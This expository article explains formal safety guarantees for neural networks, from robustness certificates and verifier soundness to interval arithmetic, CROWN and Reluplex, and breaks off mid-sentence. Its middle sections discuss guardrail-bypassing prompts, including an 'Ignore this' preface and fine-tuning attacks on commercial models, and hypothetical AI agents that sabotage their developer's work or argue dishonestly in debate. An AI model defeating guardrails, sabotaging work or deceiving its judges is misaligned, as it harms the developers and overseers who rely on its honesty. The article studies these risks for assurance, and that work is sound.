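# Formal Safety Guarantees for Neural Networks: Computing Them, Testing Them and Judging What They Assure

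## What a formal guarantee says and what assurance requires

A formal guarantee for a neural network is a mathematically proved statement about how the network behaves under stated assumptions. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science in which engineers specify mathematically what a program must do and then prove that it does so. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets a neural network's internal numbers from data, and people who inspect those numbers can rarely tell how the network will treat a new input. Proof is therefore attractive where mistakes could cause serious harm, as in aircraft collision avoidance or medical diagnosis. Assurance, by contrast, is justified confidence that a particular system, as people actually use it, is acceptably safe. A proof can contribute to that confidence, but how much depends on exactly what it covers.

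### A network, a property and a proof

Mathematically, a neural network is a function, which the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describe as a series of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, adds a list of offsets and applies a simple fixed function to every result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The output of one layer is the input of the next. The whole network is usually written f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the weights and offsets that training has fixed.

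One of Bollig's examples is a network with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. With weights of 1, 0 and −1, it computes the larger of its two inputs exactly. With weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, the same structure gives 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. The second version appears to approximate the maximum, but three outputs cannot show how large its error is on other inputs. A reader could work out that error by hand for a network this small, but not for one with millions of weights.

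Proving something about f requires stating it first. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) defines a property as a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs. A network satisfies the property if every input in the first set leads to an output in the second. Much of what people want from a network is hard to state in this form. Bollig remarks that it is extremely hard to define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who managed it would probably not need the network. But people can state the requirement that small changes to a picture must not change its label, which the field calls robustness.

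For an image of a dog, the input set could contain every image whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most a fixed amount ε. The classifier scores each possible label and picks the one with the highest score. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) expresses the output condition as a margin, h(x), which is the score of the right label minus the highest score of any other label. The property is that h(x) > 0 for every x in the input set.

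A counterexample is an image in the set for which h(x) is zero or less, and anyone can confirm one by running the network once. A certificate is the computed result that establishes the property, such as a proved lower bound of 0.4 on h(x) over the whole set. A verifier is a program that tries to produce either a certificate or a counterexample.

If each pixel in a 28-by-28 grey-scale image may move up or down by at most two brightness levels, the image has up to 5⁷⁸⁴ variants, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, which is too many to test individually. A certificate covers all of these variants but no other images, so a second photograph of the same object needs its own certificate. What the certificate guarantees also depends on the reference label. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) compares the network's label for each altered image with the label it gave the original, whether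 or not that label was correct, so a network that labels every image a cat counts as perfectly robust.

### Four kinds of guarantee

Researchers use the word "guarantee" for theorems of very different reach. The table puts the classifier into each of the four forms.

| Kind | What it ranges over | The statement, for the image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Networks that could exist | Some network of this design keeps the right label on every test image when pixels move by up to ε. |
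| Asymptotic | Sizes that grow without limit | The share of images whose label such a change can flip tends to zero as the training set grows. |
| Statistical | Inputs that arrive at random from a fixed source | With 95% confidence, this network mislabels at most 1% of images drawn and altered at random in the same way as the test images. |
| Instance-specific | Every input in a stated set, for one network | This network gives the right label to every image within ε of this one. |

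An existence proof doesn't establish how large the network is or whether training will find it. The theorem can be true even if a company's classifier fails on every image. To apply the theorem to that classifier, someone has to produce the weights of the network it describes and show that the classifier uses them. The alternative is to examine the classifier's own weights directly, which makes the existence theorem unnecessary. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), a framework for writing networks and proofs about them in one language, cites work showing that theorems about what networks can approximate must also account explicitly for rounding in finite-precision arithmetic before they apply to networks that run on a computer.

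An asymptotic bound leaves its constants unspecified. Suppose a theorem says that a classifier's error rate after training on n examples is at most C/√n, where C is a constant the theorem does not give. With 10,000 examples, the bound is C/100. That is 1% if C is 1, but if C is 300 the bound is 300%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. An assessor needs the value of C, the actual n, and evidence that the developer trained the network in the way the theorem assumes.

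The same gap exists when the quantity that grows is checking time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper arguing that AI systems should have quantitative safety guarantees, ranks verification methods from level 0 to level 10. A method that would cover every possible input if it ran forever is at level 6. Level 8 requires, among other things, a formula for how much the method has covered after a finite time, and the paper regards only the guarantees from levels 8 to 10 as strong. This ranking is a better guide for judging a product than the paper's definition of a guaranteed safe system, which is looser and accepts an asymptotic guarantee on its own.

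Statistical guarantees are numerical and usually apply to one particular network. If 299 altered images, drawn independently, all receive the right label, the error rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence, because a network with a higher rate would label all 299 correctly less than 5% of the time. Assurance also requires evidence that the inputs in use come from the same source as the sample and will continue to. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which records a meeting of researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation and others, warns that assumptions about input distributions may fail in practice. It also warns that these methods can miss rare events, and attackers deliberately look for such events.

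Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, from which they infer that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. If failures arrive at a constant rate, a million miles without one support that bound with only about 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, they support only a rate below about three per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues worry instead that human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, so that the test miles no longer represent the conditions the car faces.

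The instance-specific guarantee is the closest to a guarantee about a product, since it concerns one set of weights and covers every input in a specified set. It still applies in use only if the inputs that matter lie inside that set and the program that runs computes the function in the proof. Szász and colleagues stress that most proofs treat the network as exact arithmetic on real numbers, whereas a deployed network rounds its results and may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

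*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a review of guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems, found that papers rarely state their assumptions about the neural component, so when a guarantee fails, it is unclear whether the network was responsible. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) credits formal verification with "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", which means the guarantee applies only where those assumptions hold.

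### Sound, complete, tight and vacuous

A verifier can return "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes soundness as no missed violations and completeness as no false alarms.

Soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and one that always returns "true" is complete. Szász and colleagues describe a more realistic program that is complete but not sound, which searches for counterexamples and returns "true" if it finds none. It never rejects a robust network, because there are no counterexamples to find, but it also passes any network whose counterexamples are too hard for it to find.

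The terms "complete" and "sound" are used in different ways, which can mislead readers. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) calls a search complete if it always finds a counterexample when one exists. If such a search finds nothing, no counterexample exists, so a search that is complete in this sense makes the verdict of safety sound.

Verifiers that are both sound and complete can be very slow. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), complete verification is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. Many verifiers therefore give up completeness and keep soundness. *Vehicle* (2022) notes that when such a verifier fails to prove a property, nobody knows whether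 a counterexample exists.

Tightness is how close a proved bound lies to the true value. For example, Bollig's maximum network computes ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b) for inputs a and b. When both inputs range from 0 to 1, the largest possible output is 1. The simplest form of bound propagation bounds each unit separately. It gives an upper bound of 1 for both ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b) and a value of 0 for ReLU(−b), which add up to an upper bound of 2 on the output.

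That bound is sound but twice the true maximum, because ReLU(a − b) reaches 1 only when b is 0, while ReLU(b) reaches 1 only when b is 1. The network would meet a requirement that its output be at most 1.5, but this verifier could not prove it. In a deep network, the slack can build up from layer to layer until the bound is vacuous, meaning true but uninformative. For example, a proof that the classifier's margin never falls below −50 does not show whether the label can change.

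Suppose we instead run the same small network on 1,000 random inputs and take the largest output as the estimate, which will typically be around 0.9995. This is much closer to the true maximum than 2, but it is not a valid upper bound, because the inputs 1 and 1 give an output of 1. The error is harmless here, but in an image classifier, the inputs that the sample missed may be the ones on which the label changes.

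### From guarantee to assurance

Safety engineers define assurance in terms of claims about systems. NIST, the US standards agency, adapts its definition from an international standard and describes assurance as grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved. It adds that assurance is relative to specific claims and needs credible evidence. The current edition of that standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), has the same structure of claims, argument and evidence. The definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* requires the argument to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A robustness theorem is stated for an input set and a margin, without reference to an application or operating environment.

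Developers may need to both compute a formal guarantee and test it on a real model before it counts as assurance. If a theorem about the function f covers every image in a set, running a thousand of those images teaches nothing more about f. But the proof takes as given the premises that connect the product to f, which are facts about code, hardware and surroundings.

Dalrymple and colleagues, who favour proof, show how quickly doubt about a premise can add up. If the model of the environment is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof of safety over n steps supports a probability of safety of only (1 − ε)ⁿ in the real world. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, that is about 37%. They are equally critical of relying on testing alone, noting that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release.

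Existence theorems and asymptotic bounds, as they usually appear, are no evidence about a product if nothing has been computed for it. A theorem about every network of a certain construction can be evidence without that computation. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes networks with a requirement built into the architecture, such as a layer that gives zero probability to forbidden outputs. Similarly, if a network's last layer clips every steering command to ten degrees either way, no command exceeds ten degrees, whatever training did to the other layers, and nobody has to run a verifier to know it. Somebody does have to check that the product contains that layer and that nothing downstream alters its output. Safety engineers still disagree about how much weight a proof deserves beside other evidence.

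An assessor can examine the premises one at a time. The order below saves effort, since the assessor needs a bound before measuring its tightness, and has little reason to inspect the hardware that runs a network if the bound is vacuous. Most of the steps involve tests, chiefly to check what the proof assumes.

1. Turn the theorem into a number for this network, at its actual size and on stated inputs. If that is impossible, the theorem is background theory.
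2. Measure how tight the number is, by comparing it with the worst behaviour that anyone can find or compute exactly.
3. Check the verifier. Zhou and colleagues point out that a method can be sound on paper while the program that implements it has bugs.
4. Check that the deployed network is the one in the proof. George and colleagues list the places where the two can part, among them file export, rounding and the preparation of inputs. A certificate for the wrong preparation step is still valid, for a computation that nobody runs.
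5. Check that the property bears on safety. Without a model of the surroundings, as Dalrymple and colleagues observe, a property can relate inputs only to outputs, and harm happens further on.
6. Weigh the certificate with test results, monitoring and operating experience in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

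## Turning existence proofs and asymptotic bounds into numbers

To turn a theorem into a number, an assessor writes out its quantifiers ("for every" and "there exists") in order and finds the constants that the notation leaves out. The assessor then substitutes the real system's sizes and lists the theorem's assumptions, with a way to measure each one.

The order of the quantifiers matters because "every lock has a key" and "one key opens every lock" are different claims. Quantifiers also determine what evidence could settle a claim. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) contrasts mathematics, where a single finished proof settles the claim that a proof exists, with security, where the claim that no exploit exists covers infinitely many possible attacks. No list of failed attacks can establish that claim, so it requires a proof that covers every possible attack.

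### Certifiable networks exist, at a price

Interval arithmetic, which bounds each unit separately, is among the methods that need the least computation to certify a network. In 2019, networks trained to pass this check were much less accurate than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the best such network classified 49.49% of images correctly, while ordinary networks exceeded 95%. It was certifiably correct on 32.04% of images when each pixel could change by up to 8/255 of its range. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) asked whether a fundamental limit caused the gap in accuracy.

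They proved that for every continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and for every tolerance δ > 0, there exists a ReLU network n such that, for every box B of inputs,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n♯(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ].

Here l and u are the smallest and largest values of f on the box, and n♯(B) is the range that interval arithmetic computes for the network. Mathematicians had known for decades that networks can approximate any continuous function. The new result is that interval arithmetic, which takes little computation, can also verify the approximation.

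Baader and colleagues illustrate the difference with a function that falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as its input rises from 0 to 1. They give two ReLU networks that compute it exactly. For inputs between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives the correct output range of 0 to 1 for one network and 0 to 1.5 for the other. Two networks can therefore compute the same function while only one is easy to certify.

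The theorem establishes that a suitable network exists for each function f and tolerance δ, so each function and each tolerance may need a different network. Baader and colleagues left the network's size to future work, but their construction indicates roughly how large it is.

The proof divides the range of f into slices δ/2 thick and places a grid over the inputs, fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighboring grid points. For each slice, it constructs small subnetworks that output 1 on a chosen block of the grid and fall to 0 before the next grid points. The full network sums these outputs within each slice, caps the sum at 1, multiplies it by δ/2 and then adds the results for all slices. Interval arithmetic can add at most δ/2 of error per slice, and only a few slices near the top and bottom of the range contribute any.

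Suppose every input lies between 0 and 1 and f has a slope of at most 10, so that moving every input by at most t changes the output by at most 10t. To keep the change across a cell to 0.1, the cells must be 0.01 wide, so there are 100 along each side. That makes 10⁴ cells for 2 inputs and 100⁷⁸⁴, or 10¹⁵⁶⁸, for the 784 inputs of a 28-by-28 image. For a tolerance of 0.1, Baader and colleagues need the change per cell to be half as large, which raises the counts to 40,000 and about 10¹⁸⁰⁴.

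Building each block more efficiently barely helps. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to most common activation functions and gives a smaller subnetwork for each block. For m inputs, the subnetwork takes 4m + 2 ReLU units instead of the earlier version's 10m − 3. For the image, that is 3,138 units instead of 7,837. The construction also uses blocks of every size that fits the grid, so a block can cover any of 5,050 ranges along each dimension instead of 100. The number of cells therefore understates the worst-case number of blocks.

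These counts are for one construction, and a particular function may need a much smaller network. If f is ten times the average brightness of the image, its slope is 10, yet a single layer with 784 weights computes it exactly, and interval arithmetic gives its exact range. A useful image classifier presumably falls somewhere between these extremes, but the theorem does not determine where.

Wang and colleagues showed that, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient general method can skip the grid and convert a good network into a certifiable one. They asked how hard it is to find a network's smallest and largest outputs to within δ when all its outputs lie between 0 and 1. If δ is at least 1/2, answering 1/2 for both is always close enough. For any smaller δ, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, as with complete verification.

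The proof turns a logical formula into a network. If some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, the network's maximum is above 1/2 + δ, and otherwise it is at most 1/2 − δ. A fast way to estimate the range would therefore give a fast test of whether the formula can be satisfied, and nobody knows a fast test that works for every formula. A fast converter would supply that estimate, because its user would only have to run interval arithmetic on the converted network. This is a worst-case result about networks that encode logical formulas, and a network trained on photographs may be easier to handle.

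Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, show that even for a simple dataset, there may be no ReLU network whose robustness interval arithmetic can prove. Their dataset has three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, labelled negative, positive and negative. They require interval arithmetic to prove the right sign on every interval of radius less than 1 around each point. Neighbouring intervals can come arbitrarily close to meeting at −1 and 1, so the network's output, which is continuous, must be zero there. They prove that if a ReLU network takes the same value at two points, there is an interval strictly between them on which the bounds from interval arithmetic include that value. The bounds therefore include zero on some interval inside (−1, 1), so interval arithmetic cannot prove that the output is positive there.

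This is consistent with the theorem of Baader and colleagues, which allows a different network for each radius. For a radius of 0.9, take the target function 1 − |x|, which is at least 0.1 on the middle interval and at most −0.1 on the outer two. With a tolerance just under 0.1, their theorem guarantees a network that interval arithmetic can certify at that radius. For a radius of 0.999, it guarantees another network, whose grid is about 100 times finer. No single network can be certified this way at every radius below 1. Mirman and colleagues say their result partly explains the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10. That seems too strong, because a benchmark fixes one radius, and their theorem doesn't settle what a network can achieve at any fixed radius below the point where the classes touch.

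Their other theorem has no unspecified constants. It shows that no ReLU network with a single hidden layer can have a certified radius of α on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points spaced two units apart on a line with alternating labels. For a radius of 0.5, nine such points are enough to make certification impossible. A developer can check whether the theorem applies to a network by counting its layers.

All these proofs assume exact arithmetic on real numbers. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, showed where they can fail when a computer rounds the results. Baader and colleagues use a subnetwork that returns the smaller of two numbers. With rounding, it gives a wrong value when one number is 1 and the other is so small that adding it to 1 changes nothing. The construction of Wang and colleagues can require multipliers too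 large for the number format to represent.

Hwang and colleagues proved a stronger theorem using a different network. For any function on inputs between −1 and 1, with its values rounded to floating-point numbers, there is a floating-point network whose interval bounds match the function's true range exactly, with δ = 0. Exactness is possible because a computer can represent only finitely many inputs. Even so, the standard 32-bit format has about 2.1 billion numbers from −1 to 1, so 784 inputs can take more than 10⁷³¹³ combinations of values. Unlike most existence proofs, theirs comes with a published Python program that carries out the construction.

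One consequence is that, for any ideal classifier that is robust, there is a network that makes the same predictions and can be proved robust with interval arithmetic. An assessor cannot treat this as a guarantee for a product that classifies photographs, because nobody has an ideal classifier for photographs.

Existence theorems are still useful for deciding what research to pursue. A developer whose certified network is inaccurate can rule out the explanation that no network could do better. As Baader and colleagues point out, either the network was too small or training failed to find the right weights, and people can work on both problems. The theorem gives no estimate of how long that will take. Six years later, Hwang and colleagues still put the accuracy of the best provably robust networks on CIFAR-10 below 63%, compared with more than 99% for ordinary networks.

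### A prompt for every guardrail

Existence theorems can also count against safety. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), a scientist at NIST, argues that for every finite set of guardrails there is some prompt that defeats it. Guardrails are the filters and rules that stop a language model from answering unacceptable requests. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published his argument in May 2026.

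His proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and Vassilev assumes that there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, so the statement is true of some of them. If a checker could verify a proof of the statement for one such prompt x, a program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found that proof, and then output x.

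This search program needs only some fixed code and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. If n is a million and the fixed code takes 10,000 bits, the whole program has about 10,020 bits. This short program would output x, contradicting the checker's verification that every program that outputs x is long. So the checker can never verify the statement for any prompt, even where it is true.

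The problem is that the unprovable statement is about the length of programs that print a prompt, and a guardrail never has to prove anything about that length. It only has to decide whether to block the prompt. Vassilev also draws x from the set of prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so by his own definition the guardrail has already blocked the prompt used in the proof.

A guardrail that blocks everything is a simple counterexample, because no harmful prompt gets past it. A more useful one accepts only the questions on a list of 1,000, all of which staff can test in advance. Neither would suit a general chatbot, but both are finite sets of guardrails, and the argument does not show how a prompt would defeat them. The conclusion needs the further premise that the system must accept almost anything people might write.

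*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes that trade-off explicit for a guardrail between an AI agent and the computer it uses. Such a guardrail is sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. For any dangerous behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can be both sound and complete. A finite blacklist cannot be sound, because infinitely many programs share the behaviour. A designer must therefore accept missed dangers or false alarms, and the theorem sets no minimum rate for either.

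Vassilev also gives a second proof for real models, which accept only a limited amount of text. But if the number of possible prompts is finite, a finite table could in principle hold the right verdict for each one. The table would be far too large to build, but that is a practical obstacle. One branch of this second proof covers the case where the statement about program length is false. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to prove that statement as confirming the theorem, although a checker should fail to prove false statements.

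Some of his assumptions can be tested by experiment. To show that the set of unacceptable prompts is infinite, he assumes that a harmful prompt stays harmful after a harmless preface, such as a request about the weather followed by "Ignore this". A tester could add prefaces of increasing length to a few hundred known attacks and count how many still work.

His conclusion may well be right about the chatbots people use. The tests he cites, in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded nearly every time, support it better than the theorem does. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* also reports that fine-tuning attacks got past the safeguards of Claude Haiku in 72% of cases and of GPT-4o in 57%, but fine-tuning alters the model's weights, so those figures are not evidence about prompts.

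A defender mainly needs to know how much it costs to find the prompt, and the theorem doesn't quantify that. If each attempt costs one cent, an attacker can expect to spend about $100 when one attempt in 10,000 succeeds and about $10 million when one in a billion does, although a successful prompt exists in both cases. Vassilev accepts that his proof gives attackers no method for finding one, and in NIST's announcement he describes the aim as a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

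Red teams, who attack a system on its owner's behalf, can roughly measure progress toward that aim by recording how many attempts and hours each successful attack takes before and after every update. Their figures apply only to the methods they tried, and a cleverer attacker may succeed with much less effort.

### The hidden constants and premises of debate

The grid example shows how little use a theorem can be once real sizes are substituted. Theorems about debate hold up better with real sizes, and their problems lie mostly in their assumptions. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI safety via debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question too complex for the human judge to settle alone, in the hope that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one.

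Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. A task is a long computation that consults the oracle along the way, such as checking a contract clause by clause. Roughly, one player sets out the computation, the other can point to a flaw, and the judge asks people about a single disputed step instead of the whole computation.

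Their basic theorem covers any task that takes T steps and S units of memory. It provides a debate in which the honest player does O(T log T) work, the judge does O(S log T) work, and people answer O(1) questions, where O(·) leaves out constant factors. The honest player wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing time. In the 2018 proposal, the honest side might have needed exponentially many steps.

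For a task of a million steps, log₂ T is about 20, so the honest player takes about 20 million steps, times an unknown constant. If the task needs 10,000 units of memory, the judge takes about 200,000 steps, times another constant. Both are feasible unless the constants are very large. O(1) means only that the number of human questions doesn't grow with the task, so it could be 1 or 1,000. At five minutes a question, each debate would take five minutes of human time in the first case and 83 hours in the second. An assessor can find the constants by implementing the protocol in the proof and counting the steps and questions. T is harder to find, because nobody knows how many steps a thorough human review of a research project would take.

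The definition also allows for judges who are sometimes wrong. The judge must accept a true claim with some probability above 1/2 and a false one with some probability below 1/2, and repetition widens the gap. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended their results to oracles whose answers vary randomly, and formalized their main theorem about such oracles in Lean, a program that checks proofs. This makes a logical error in the proof unlikely, but it doesn't show whether people behave like the oracle.

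The theorem establishes that a winning honest strategy exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose to find it by self-play, in which the models practise against each other. One premise is that this training produces players close to equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing strategy. In use, no human takes part, and people trust the first model's output as long as the second raises no objection. The assurance therefore depends on how good the second model is at finding flaws.

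Being close to equilibrium on average may not be enough. Suppose the first player gives a false answer to 1% of questions and the second player misses every one. The second player's win rate is then only one percentage point below its best possible win rate, so it might look nearly optimal in training. Testers can check for this by planting known errors in long arguments and measuring how many the second player finds. They should report results separately for rare and subtle errors, since a dishonest first player would choose those.

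Another premise is that human errors are bounded and not all in the same direction. If each judgement is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 25 judgements is right about 98% of the time. If the same misleading phrase fools every judge, 25 judgements are no more accurate than one. The theorem defines the correct answer by the oracle's replies, so a debate can work perfectly and still reproduce a bias that all the judges share. Experiments on questions with known answers can measure both the error rate and how strongly judges' errors are correlated. They are less informative about the questions debate is meant for, which no human can yet answer.

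The honest player must also be able to find the flaw in a dishonest argument. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which a dishonest debater makes an argument whose flaw is very hard to locate. If an argument rests on 1,000 sub-claims and one is false, an honest opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which sub-claim to attack, and a random choice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the false one. *How to Avoid Debate* studies protocols with a single prover and no opponent.

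*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) takes a different approach. One player, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability but doesn't have to identify the false one. The prover must then challenge an estimate. The paper shows that an honest player can win using about as much computation as its opponent, provided that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion.

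Stability is a restrictive condition. Small doubts about 1,000 independent sub-claims add up as they did over 1,000 steps in the example from Dalrymple and colleagues. If the probability of each sub-claim rises from 0.999 to 0.9999, the probability of the conclusion rises from about 37% to about 90%, so an error of less than 0.001 in each estimate changes the verdict. Researchers could take real arguments from science or software review, shift the estimates slightly and count how often the conclusion changes. If most of the arguments that matter are unstable, the theorem rarely applies.

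The UK AI Security Institute seeks asymptotic guarantees despite these gaps because once a system is more capable than its evaluators, they may be unable to tell from its answers whether it is honest. Tests alone therefore cannot settle the question, so the Institute's alignment team wants to combine theory about what training leads to at equilibrium with experiments on what training actually produces. This division of labour is sensible, although most of the assurance then has to come from the experiments.

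*An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI research agent that works inside an AI company and could sabotage the company's work. It sets out four conditions for debate training to make the agent safe: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate implies that it is mostly honest, it stays honest in use, and the setting tolerates some errors. Debate theorems support only the second condition, and only under their own premises. The other three need evidence about the particular agent and the company that runs it.

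The experiments so far mostly concern the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories they could not read. Both human and AI judges did better after a debate between models that had the text. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned a side at random. Debate also improved on letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but results on other tasks were mixed. Neither group trained its debaters towards an equilibrium or tested the stability of their arguments, so both premises still need their own experiments.

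## Computing guaranteed bounds on a trained network

Verifiers compute guarantees about a trained network with a handful of methods, which differ in how long they take and how tight their bounds are. A network with two inputs is enough to compare them. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be

y = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose y is the correct label's margin over its only rival, so the property to prove is that y > 0 for every allowed input. Let z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. If both are positive, the ReLUs add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, the ReLUs add up to that value, which is also at most 2. The true minimum of y is therefore 0.5, so the property holds.

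Nobody can reason this way by hand about a network with thousands of ReLUs. Much of the evidence on how well programs do it comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) report its two latest rounds.

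### Interval bounds and linear relaxation

Interval bound propagation uses the interval arithmetic described earlier to pass ranges through the network one layer at a time. To get the upper bound of a weighted sum, it takes the top of an input's range where the weight is positive and the bottom where the weight is negative. For the lower bound, it uses the opposite ends. Applying ReLU to both ends of the resulting range gives the input range for the next layer.

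In the example, z₁ and z₂ both range from −2 to 2, so each ReLU ranges from 0 to 2, and y is at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. This bound is too low to prove the property. As with the maximum network earlier, interval arithmetic does not account for the two sums sharing an input. x₂ would have to be 1 for z₁ to reach 2 and −1 for z₂ to reach 2, so they cannot both reach 2 at once. Interval arithmetic is fast, taking about as long as running the network twice, so developers can repeat it at every step of training to produce networks that are easy to certify.

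Linear relaxation keeps track of the shared inputs. The best-known version is CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018. It works in four steps:

1. Find a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the input z of every ReLU.
2. If l is at least 0, replace the ReLU with z. If u is at most 0, replace it with 0. These ReLUs are called stable, and the replacement is exact.
3. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is unstable. Enclose it between two straight lines. The upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the ReLU's values at l and u. The lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.
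4. Work backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with whichever line keeps the bound valid, until the formula contains only the network's inputs. Then take the worst case over their ranges.

With limits of −2 and 2, the upper line is 0.5z + 1. Substituting it for both ReLUs gives

y ≥ 2.5 − (0.5z₁ + 1) − (0.5z₂ + 1) = 0.5 − x₁ ≥ −0.5.

The x₂ terms cancel, which improves the bound from −1.5 to −0.5. The remaining error comes from the lines. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both sums equal 1, and the line allows each ReLU to be 1.5 when its true value is 1.

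The upper bound on y depends on the lower lines. If α is 1 for both ReLUs, y is at most 2.5 − 2x₁, which can be as high as 4.5. If α is 0, the bound is 2.5, which is the true maximum. The refinement α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, adjusting them in small steps that tighten the bound. α-CROWN cannot improve the lower bound of −0.5, which uses only the upper lines. Several other verifiers, including PyRAT and CORA, use zonotopes, geometric sets that also record how different quantities depend on the same inputs.

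### Exact methods

Satisfiability solving searches for a counterexample and proves the property by showing that none exists. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, does this by extending the simplex method, a standard way to find numbers that satisfy a set of linear conditions. In the example, the solver looks for an input with y ≤ 0. It treats the ReLU outputs as separate unknowns, a₁ and a₂, which must be at least 0 and sum to at least 2.5. At first it leaves out the requirement that a₁ = ReLU(z₁) and a₂ = ReLU(z₂).

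The simplex method might return x₁ = x₂ = 0 with a₁ = a₂ = 1.25. This meets all the linear conditions, but ReLU(0) is 0, not 1.25. The solver then tries to repair one ReLU at a time. Moving to x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.25 makes z₁ equal to 1.25, which repairs the first ReLU. But z₂ is now 0.75, and lowering a₂ to match it would raise y to 0.5.

When repairs to a ReLU keep failing, Reluplex splits the problem into one case in which z is at most 0 and another in which z is at least 0. The ReLU is a simple linear function in each. Here the solver ends up with three cases, and none has a solution:

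- If z₁ ≤ 0, then a₁ is 0 and a₂ would have to be at least 2.5, but it cannot exceed 2.
- If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, then 2x₁ would have to be at least 2.5, but it cannot exceed 2.
- If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, then x₁ + x₂ would have to be at least 2.5, but it cannot exceed 2.

So no input gives y ≤ 0, and the property holds. The solver delays splitting because n unstable ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which allows up to about 10⁹⁰ combinations. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2025 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance.

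One of the three, NeuralSAT, is a modern satisfiability solver. When a combination of signs leads to a contradiction, NeuralSAT records the signs responsible and never tries them together again. It also uses relaxed bounds to detect contradictions early.

Mixed-integer programming finds the minimum itself. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake applied it to robustness in a 2019 paper. For each unstable ReLU, they add a switch d that must be 0 or 1, together with four inequalities:

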